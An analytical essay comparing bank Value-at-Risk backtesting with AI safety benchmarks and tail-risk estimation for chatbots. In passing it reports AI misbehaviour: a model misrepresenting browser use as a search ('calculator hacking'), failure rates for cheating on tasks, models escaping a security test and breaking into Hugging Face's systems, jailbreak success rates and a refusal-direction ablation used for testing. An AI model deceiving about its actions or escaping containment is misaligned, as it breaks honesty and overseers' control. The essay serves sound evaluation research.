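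Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, also found that at four of six large American banks, the average VaR between January 1998 and March 2000 was from 1.6 to more than three times the loss it was meant to estimate.

Overstating risk is compatible with gaming, because the penalties for exceptions give banks a reason to report a high VaR even though it raises their capital requirement. *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001) points out that supervisors raise the capital requirement of a bank with too many exceptions but do nothing to a bank with too few. When capital is plentiful, a bank can avoid these penalties at little cost by reporting a high VaR, but doing so becomes expensive when capital is scarce. The same bank could therefore reasonably overstate its risk in 2005 and understate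 it in 2008.

Banks with a high VaR in calm years still suffered large losses. In Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample, nearly all the days when losses exceeded VaR came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund almost collapsed. At two of the banks, losses on those days exceeded VaR by an average of more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results. If daily results followed a bell curve, the chance of a loss even one standard deviation beyond a 99% VaR would be 0.04 percent.

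Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a much simpler model for comparison. It ignored what each bank held and forecast the next day's volatility from the bank's recent profits and losses. At most of the banks, the model's VaR was lower on average than the bank's own, yet its worst misses were no larger because it rose faster when markets became turbulent. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, report the same pattern a decade later. Banks' VaRs were highly conservative before the crisis but too low during it, when losses exceeded them too often and in clusters.

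Some of the apparent overstatement may have come from how banks tested VaR rather than from caution. VaR estimates losses on the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but the profits that banks compare with it often include customer fees and gains from trading during the day. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $10 million and earns $3 million a day in fees. Its positions would have to lose more than $13 million before it recorded an exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against such profits, and that faulty models could pass as a result. This is another reason to doubt that a year without exceptions proves a VaR is too high.

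### Lower figures within the rules

A bank can report less risk without a spreadsheet error, because supervisors let banks make many of the modelling decisions themselves. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, estimates the effect of three of these decisions by comparing the choices that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 with the VaRs they reported.

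| Decision | Option that goes with a higher VaR | Difference in reported VaR |
|---|---|---|
| How to simulate future market moves | Monte Carlo simulation, instead of methods such as historical simulation | 10 percent |
| How to get a ten-day figure | Multiplying the one-day VaR by √10, instead of calculating ten days directly | 13 percent |
| How much past data to use | More than the required one year | 50 percent |

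The rules allow all of these options. Outside periods of high volatility, banks that chose the options with lower VaRs did not have frequent exceptions, so backtesting seldom led to a penalty. Counting exceptions can therefore miss a figure well below what another permitted method would give. AI developers have some of the same freedom in choosing which test results to publish.

Mariathasan and colleagues also found that banks with low equity were, on average, 30 percent less likely to make conservative choices. These banks tended to avoid Monte Carlo simulation and to use no more data than the rules required, as one would expect if they wanted to save capital. They were also less likely to calculate the ten-day figure directly, which fits this explanation less well because direct calculation is associated with a lower VaR. Some of the differences may reflect cost and convenience, since Monte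 Carlo models are harder to build and run.

Levin wanted regulators to consider making every bank use the same standard models. This would stop a bank from picking the model that makes it look safest, and would make banks' figures easier to compare. But if the standard model missed a risk, every bank would miss it at once. Mariathasan and colleagues warn that banks' models have already been growing more alike without such a rule.

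## AI safety benchmarks that report a pass rate

An outside safety benchmark, like the standard risk models Levin wanted for banks, leaves developers less room to pick a flattering measure. When MLCommons tests chatbots on AILuminate, it gives them all the same test, and developers don't choose the official prompts or the judge. The grade can still leave out most of what a buyer needs to know about harm.

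### How AILuminate arrives at a grade

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind version 1.0, which is still the current safety benchmark. Five of the benchmark's twelve hazard categories are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings.

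A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. For example, a response may describe chemical weapons but may not help anyone make one. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. Raters fail even a correct answer about voting times if it has no disclaimer.

Three contractors supplied most of the prompts. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Half imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. The other half imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

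To prepare the language models that act as the judge, MLCommons collected chatbot responses to practice prompts, had three people label each response as violating or not, and used the majority label. It trained some of the models further on these labels, gave others written instructions, and combined their verdicts using a secret rule. A developer with access to the judge could use it to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

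The score is the failure rate in percent, and every grade except "Excellent" depends on the ratio of that score to the reference system's score. Suppose a chatbot gives 96 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts, for a score of 0.8 percent. If the reference system scores 2 percent, the ratio is 0.4, which is below the 0.5 cut-off for "Very Good".

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If better small models bring that score down to 1 percent, the chatbot's ratio rises to 0.8 and its grade drops to "Good", even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A bank's VaR, by contrast, doesn't depend on how other banks are doing.

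Ghosh and colleagues think the judge is the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few violating responses as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that the reference's score has the same bias, so the bias affects grades much less than scores.

The bias only partly cancels, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge catches 90 percent of violating responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable ones. A reference that truly fails on 0.5 percent of prompts would score about 1.4 percent, and a chatbot that truly fails on 1.5 percent would score about 2.3 percent. The true ratio is 3, which is "Poor", but the measured ratio is about 1.6, which is "Fair". False alarms push every ratio towards 1. They would also make "Excellent" unattainable, because that grade allows only about 12 violations in 12,000 responses and the judge would wrongly flag about 120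 from a flawless chatbot.

### Equal failure rates, unequal harm

Even a perfect judge would only sort responses into violating and non-violating. If chatbots A and B each fail on 120 of the 12,000 prompts, they get the same pass rate. But all of A's failures could be missing disclaimers, while B leaves out 117 disclaimers and gives usable instructions for a weapon three times.

| | Model A | Model B |
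|---|---|---|
| Missing disclaimers | 120 | 117 |
| Usable weapon instructions | 0 | 3 |
| Failure rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total harm if one set of instructions counts as 100 missing disclaimers | 120 | 417 |
| Total harm if it counts as 10,000 | 120 | 30,117 |

The overall grades are the same. MLCommons also grades each category separately, which helps a little. Model B fails on 0.3 percent of the weapons prompts, which earns a "Good" if the reference fails on 0.5 percent. The grade would be the same whether the three failing responses barely broke the rule or contained a complete working procedure.

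The usual remedy is to weight the failures:

H = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) ÷ n,

where f is 1 for a violating response and 0 otherwise, and w is the severity of that failure. If every w is 1, H is the ordinary failure rate. So an unweighted score also contains a judgment about severity, namely that all failures are equally bad.

The result depends heavily on the weights someone chooses. In the table, Model B is 3.5 times as bad under one set of weights and about 250 times as bad under the other. A tester can weight each prompt in advance, but then a vague answer to a question about nerve gas counts as much as a recipe. Weighting the responses instead avoids this, but the judge must then decide how bad each response is and has more chances to be wrong.

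Ghosh and colleagues mention a graded scale only as a possible improvement, but the idea now has more support. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes the severity of harm in its definition of what a safety evaluation measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The scale is modeled on a scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws.

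### How common pass–fail scoring is

AILuminate is typical in this respect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks from the main machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences and from a preprint library. It found that 166 of them (79 percent) use the share of tests passed or failed as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

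The review also classed 170 of the benchmarks, or 81 percent, as testing only known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers already expect, for instance by generating jailbreaks automatically. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

Yu and colleagues included tests of bias, privacy and robustness among the safety benchmarks behind these percentages, and stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. Although a test of gender stereotypes may need a severity scale less than a test of whether a model helps with weapons, 14 out of 210 is still very few.

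### From a failure rate to harm in use

A benchmark also fixes how often each kind of request appears. AILuminate gives every category 1,000 prompts, but real users don't divide their requests equally. Yu and colleagues correct for this with a simple calculation:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The results for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, are as follows.

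| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected harmful responses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | about 20,600 |
| Violence and extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | about 2,500 |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | about 80 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are nearly equal, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of eight. Yu and colleagues say the similar scores imply deployment risks that differ about tenfold.

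The tenfold gap is between two kinds of content, not between two models. Within one category, the calculation multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so the ranking of models stays the same. Models with similar overall scores can still differ, but by less in these data. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 82.7 and 82.8 percent of all requests. Adding up the study's four categories gives about 1.3 harmful responses per hundred queries for Claude 3 Haiku and 2.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second figure is about 50 percent higher, which matters to a buyer but is far less than a tenfold difference. Larger gaps could arise if two companies offered the same model to very different users.

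Frequency isn't harm either. On frequency alone, sexual content looks like the main problem, though a single useful answer to a terrorist could outweigh all of it. So Yu and colleagues add severity in a second calculation, which estimates what copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five rough quantities:

- a failure rate of 1 in 100 on jailbreak prompts about copyright;
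- 1 jailbreak attempt per 100 real queries;
- 1 lawsuit per 1,000 alleged infringements;
- about 3 million queries a year;
- about $32,000 per case, from 202 American court awards.

The result is around $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer it to illustrate the method and invite others to substitute their own figures.

The calculation shows how easily a risk measure can include severity and still leave out most of the tail, meaning the rare and extreme outcomes. VaR's critics would recognise this weakness. The $32,000 is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. The study reports a range of $345 to $2.9 million, two standard deviations either side of the middle. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their ordinary average is about thirteen times the typical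 award, and the expected cost is well over $100,000 a year. Yu and colleagues say they meant to show typical conditions, not the worst cases.

### Hostile prompts and calm data

UBS's five years of data consisted mostly of good days, but every AILuminate prompt imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. A bank would introduce a comparable bias if it calculated its VaR from market crashes alone. In WildChat, recognisable jailbreaks make up about 1 percent of queries. A chatbot that fails on 1 percent of AILuminate's prompts therefore probably fails on a much smaller share of everything people ask it.

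The prompts are also mild because none of the imitated users is an expert or gets a second try. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted the attack to a particular model would get a much higher failure rate. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but that every model tested was less safe under jailbreak prompts. Even an ordinary harmful request may succeed if a user repeats it often enough.

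MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. The draft version focuses on open-weight models and doesn't name them in its results.

The closer parallel with UBS is the reliance on known risks. Historical simulation can't produce a market move worse than any in its sample, and a fixed set of prompts can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to write a prompt about. But the first of the four questions is whether harm arose in conditions that the test lacked, and none of these studies traces an actual injury or crime to a gap in AILuminate. A failure like the one from calm data is therefore a reasonable but undocumented worry for this benchmark. No such case is needed to show that the score doesn't reflect severity, because that follows from how MLCommons calculates it.

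### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

A buyer might also ask which benchmarks deserve trust. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* with a scoring system called BenchRisk. They read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, along with 196 precautions against them.

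Each of the 57 problems has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A precaution lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it, a problem with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

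| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (private version) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ, a test of social bias | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| AIR 2024 | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 34 |

All 26 benchmarks have significant risk left in at least one area. Most do very badly on longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays useful as developers learn its contents. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can check the work, but the questions can then leak into training data. AILuminate does better because MLCommons keeps its official prompts and judge secret, but this means outsiders can't fully check its grades.

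AILuminate has the highest mean by a wide margin, but at least one of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate. The scores also depend heavily on judgment. When five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark creators to score themselves in future and won't ask them for evidence. The creators know their own work best, but banks could have made the same argument for calculating their own VaR.

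A high BenchRisk score means that users are less likely to misunderstand a benchmark's results, but those results may still omit the size of the harm.

### The case for a single score

Before standard benchmarks, a model's safety record was often patchy or missing. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *HELM Safety*, when they launched a common set of five safety tests at Stanford. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but by March 2024 developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. Companies chose which few to report, so nobody could compare the results. A public score from the same test solves much of this problem, although some companies opt out. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results.

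A single grade is also easy to use. Peter Mattson, a chair of the AILuminate project, told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that the aim was "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". It can also take few questions to produce. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score, a saving of 97 to 99 percent.

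This suggests that a short summary loses less information than one might fear, at least about how models compare. It is weaker evidence about rare and severe failures. A question that almost every model passes does little to distinguish between models, however severe the occasional failure would be, so a tester who kept only the ten most informative questions might well drop it.

Perhaps the best defence is that a benchmark's developers need not claim to measure total risk. MLCommons says that its tests have only "negative predictive power": a bad result reveals a weakness, but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. This limit is fair, and it would answer most of the criticism if people used the grade only to reject systems. But Ghosh and colleagues also want the grade to help non-technical users decide whether to release or buy a system. To approve a system, those users need some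 assurance that it is safe, and a good grade can't give that assurance by MLCommons' account.

Narrowing what a single score includes can make it more useful. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations but covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. This works as a crude severity weighting because it leaves out minor failures, such as missing disclaimers, that could obscure serious ones, such as help with weapons. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. As a result, a model can make up for dangerous answers with helpful ones. Suppose refusals count twice as much as harmless answers. A model that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones scores 89.3. Another that refuses 95 percent and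 answers 90 percent scores 93.3, although it complies with five times as many harmful requests.

The testing company Gray Swan avoids that trade-off by publishing a separate failure rate for each hazard. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a failure rate of 5.7 percent for chemical misuse, 6.2 percent for biological misuse and 8.0 percent for cheating on ordinary tasks. Readers can weight these rates to suit their needs, which would probably differ between a hospital and a software company. But each rate only measures how often the model fails, so a reader who wants to know how bad the worst chemical answer is has to read the answers.

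## Harmful answers that appear only after many attempts

AILuminate scores one answer to each prompt, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time because it normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability. A model that refuses a request once may therefore comply on the five-hundredth try.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often harmful answers appear only after many attempts. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak. Five small open-weight models, all trained to refuse such requests, first answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. The models then answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness.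 A judge model scored each answer at one of five levels from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

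The ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also reversed as the number of answers per request grew. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen with up to about 1,000 answers per request, but to more requests beyond that point. Similarly, one portfolio can have a lower VaR than another at 95% but a higher one at 99.9%. A buyer who compared these models using only a few answers per request could end up with the worse one for users who keep trying.

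The 74.0 percent is not the failure rate for a single try. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries is 63 percent (1 − 0.9999^10,000), but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal.

So many tries also give the judge many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63 percent of requests. But if the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model's answers, the result for Olmo-3-7B limits false alarms to at most 17.9 percent of requests, so they can't explain most of Llama's 74.0 percent.

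### Estimating a rare failure from fewer answers

Testing a model 10,000 times on each of 313 requests requires more than three million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. The tester samples from a different source, in which the event is common, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the sources.

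Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Suppose the tester also has an unsafe version of the model, which gives the same harmful answer one time in ten. A thousand answers from the unsafe version include about 100 harmful ones. The unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each of these harmful answers, so the tester counts each as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The total is 0.1 in 1,000 answers, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate.

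Real answers differ in how much likelier the unsafe version makes them, so each gets its own weight:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where k is the number of answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference is a direction associated with refusal, and they partly remove that direction. If they removed too much, the unsafe version would mostly produce answers that the original hardly ever gives. Those answers would have almost no weight, so the estimate would depend on a few answers with large weights. They therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original, for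 instance by using it only for the first few words and the original for the rest.

The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But the comparison used 10,000 plainly sampled answers per request and left out requests for which none of them was harmful. It therefore provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for much smaller probabilities, such as its estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4's risk on one request.

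Such a low estimate may not mean much in practice, because it applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about one in eight million for a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28 percent for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A chatbot with millions of users will receive many wordings of the same question even if nobody is attacking it.

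The method needs the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed system. The experiments covered single questions to small models that don't reason at length before answering, and the percentages may be very different for leading commercial systems. The judge rates harmfulness on five levels, but the estimates use only whether an answer reaches 0.75, so they don't show how far the worst answers exceed that threshold.

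RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need weights and keeps a graded measure. It estimates the probability of a rare outcome in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce answers longer than 1,000 words, a tenth of those prompts produce more than 3,000 words, and a tenth of those produce more than 10,000, then the chance of an answer longer than 10,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage, the tester keeps the prompts with the most extreme results and generates similar ones, so few answers are wasted.

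Eshra and colleagues could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 answers, including for the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probability of exceeding a stated severity resembles VaR much more than a pass rate does. But so far they have measured only excessively long and repetitive answers, which cost money but don't endanger anyone. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

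### Forecasting the riskiest request

A released chatbot receives far more distinct requests than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set will be. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The highest p in 1,000 requests is usually higher than the highest in 100, and the forecast depends on how fast this maximum grows as more requests are added.

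Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes the far tail of many distributions without requiring a model of the rest. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores lie on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b,

where ψ(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds. They find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

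The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose p, the chance of a harmful answer, is about 1 in 22,000 for the riskiest of 100 requests and about 1 in 150 for the riskiest of 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log p has fallen from about 10 to 5. If it halves again to 2.5, p is 8 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests. Another halving makes it 29 percent for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who saw no harmful answer among the first 1,000 requests could therefore have good reason to expect one later.

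Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using computer-generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the models and numbers of requests they tried, 72 percent did. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more, though mostly where both the forecast and the true probability were tiny.

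The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues single out these underestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72 percent of the time. Similarly, when a bank assumes normally distributed returns, ordinary days determine its estimate of the worst ones.

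Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation such tests need, since it estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a request.

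Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most a thousand times the original number of requests, because they had to be able to check the result. A popular chatbot would need a longer extrapolation. Ten points are also a weak basis for estimating the shape of a tail, and the same problem affects expected shortfall. Most importantly, the method assumes that later requests will be like those in the test. UBS wrongly assumed that later conditions would be like those in its historical data. For a chatbot, the assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it.

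### How much a clean test can prove

Without a method for rare events, a tester has to rely on the number of tests. Suppose that a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which that chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion requests at that rate |
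|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 million |
| 12,000 (AILuminate's official set) | 0.025% | 250,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would still have about 1,000 failures daily.

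Importance sampling can also reduce the number of tests when failures are concentrated in particular prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small fraction of school mathematics questions accounted for a disproportionate share of models' errors. The study sampled those questions more heavily and corrected for the oversampling, which allowed it to estimate error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent to within about 1 percent of their value.

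The 3/n rule depends on independent tests, a correct judge and a sample that matches real use. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) stresses that requests differ between users and over time, so a bound that holds for one group may not hold for another. Repeating a single prompt three million times sets a bound only for that prompt, which may be a poor guide to other prompts, as the reworded requests show.

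Bank supervisors have far fewer observations, because their backtest covers about 250 trading days. The Basle Committee published the resulting error rates along with the rules. If a bank's 99% VaR is correct and the days are independent, the bank still has a 10.8 percent chance of five or more exceptions, which would put it in the yellow zone. If the VaR covers only 98 percent of days, the bank has a 43.9 percent chance of staying in the green zone.

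Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, only 1.4 percent of correct models would land in it by chance, but 76.4 percent of the 98% models would fall below it. With 1,000 days of data, a boundary at 15 exceptions would bring the two errors down to about 8 and 10 percent. But 1,000 trading days is four years, during which both the bank's holdings and the market change.

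A chatbot tester can distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent much more reliably. With 12,000 prompts, the tester would expect 120 failures at the lower rate and 240 at the higher. A boundary at 180 would misclassify either model less than once in 10,000 tests. If the result still looked odd, the tester could run the same model again the next day with new prompts, whereas UBS could not rerun the third quarter of 2007 to check whether its 16 exceptions were due to chance.

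The bank's advantage is that each of its 250 results is a real profit or loss on the positions whose risk it estimated, and arrives within a day. Those results are only as reliable as the prices used to calculate them, as the case of UBS's super senior tranches shows. The chatbot tester has 12,000 results, but they are a judge's verdicts on answers to simulated users.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

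OpenAI has come closest to backtesting an AI model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. A judge model counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, which gives a forecast for each kind. After the release, the same judge counts such instances in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

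| Type of banned content, per 100,000 answers | Previous model (GPT-5.2), actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

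Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Berkowitz and O'Brien's simple model, which ignored what banks held, did similarly well against the banks' own VaRs. But a developer most needs a warning when behaviour changes, and the simulation was more accurate than the naive assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Many of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, and OpenAI can probably reduce those differences.

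The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Their data also leave out business customers and conversations with attached files, among other things. Outsiders don't have the private conversations, and when Williams and colleagues used public ones from WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

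Even the "actual" column contains only a judge's counts of bad answers, not counts of injuries or crimes. VaR estimates trading losses, which are themselves the harm, but a conversation log usually doesn't show what the user did with an answer.

### What incident records can and cannot check

Researchers mostly depend on the press to find out about harm outside the conversation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups 11 of them under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal danger.

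OpenAI's figures suggest that the 11 entries may cover only a small part of the problem. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a billion answers would include about 37,000 with banned self-harm content. Most of these answers probably hurt nobody, and some of the 11 entries are allegations that no court has settled. A developer therefore can't use either number to work out how many people came to harm, or to check whether a safety score was too low or too high.

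The number of new entries isn't a reliable guide to trends either. It rose from 109 in the previous three months to 148, but many of the new entries describe older events. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then worked backwards through the local press. This produced a cluster of entries from Kosovo, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. For the earlier roundup, Atherton had searched news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents missing from the database. A bank's exceptions would be equally hard to interpret if their number depended on which trading desks someone had time to check.

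The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news articles, listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026, while the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,697. The OECD's total is about ten times larger partly because it includes hazards and partly because the AI Incident Database uses human editors. Both collections depend on publicity. Our World in Data notes that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage. A harmful answer that a user follows in private may never reach either collection.

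Whether AI incidents appear to be rising or falling depends on the measure. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither divides the number of incidents by the number of times people used AI, which a failure rate would require.

Developers know more about their own systems, but they don't always look for problems or disclose them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that other developers then quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California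 officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

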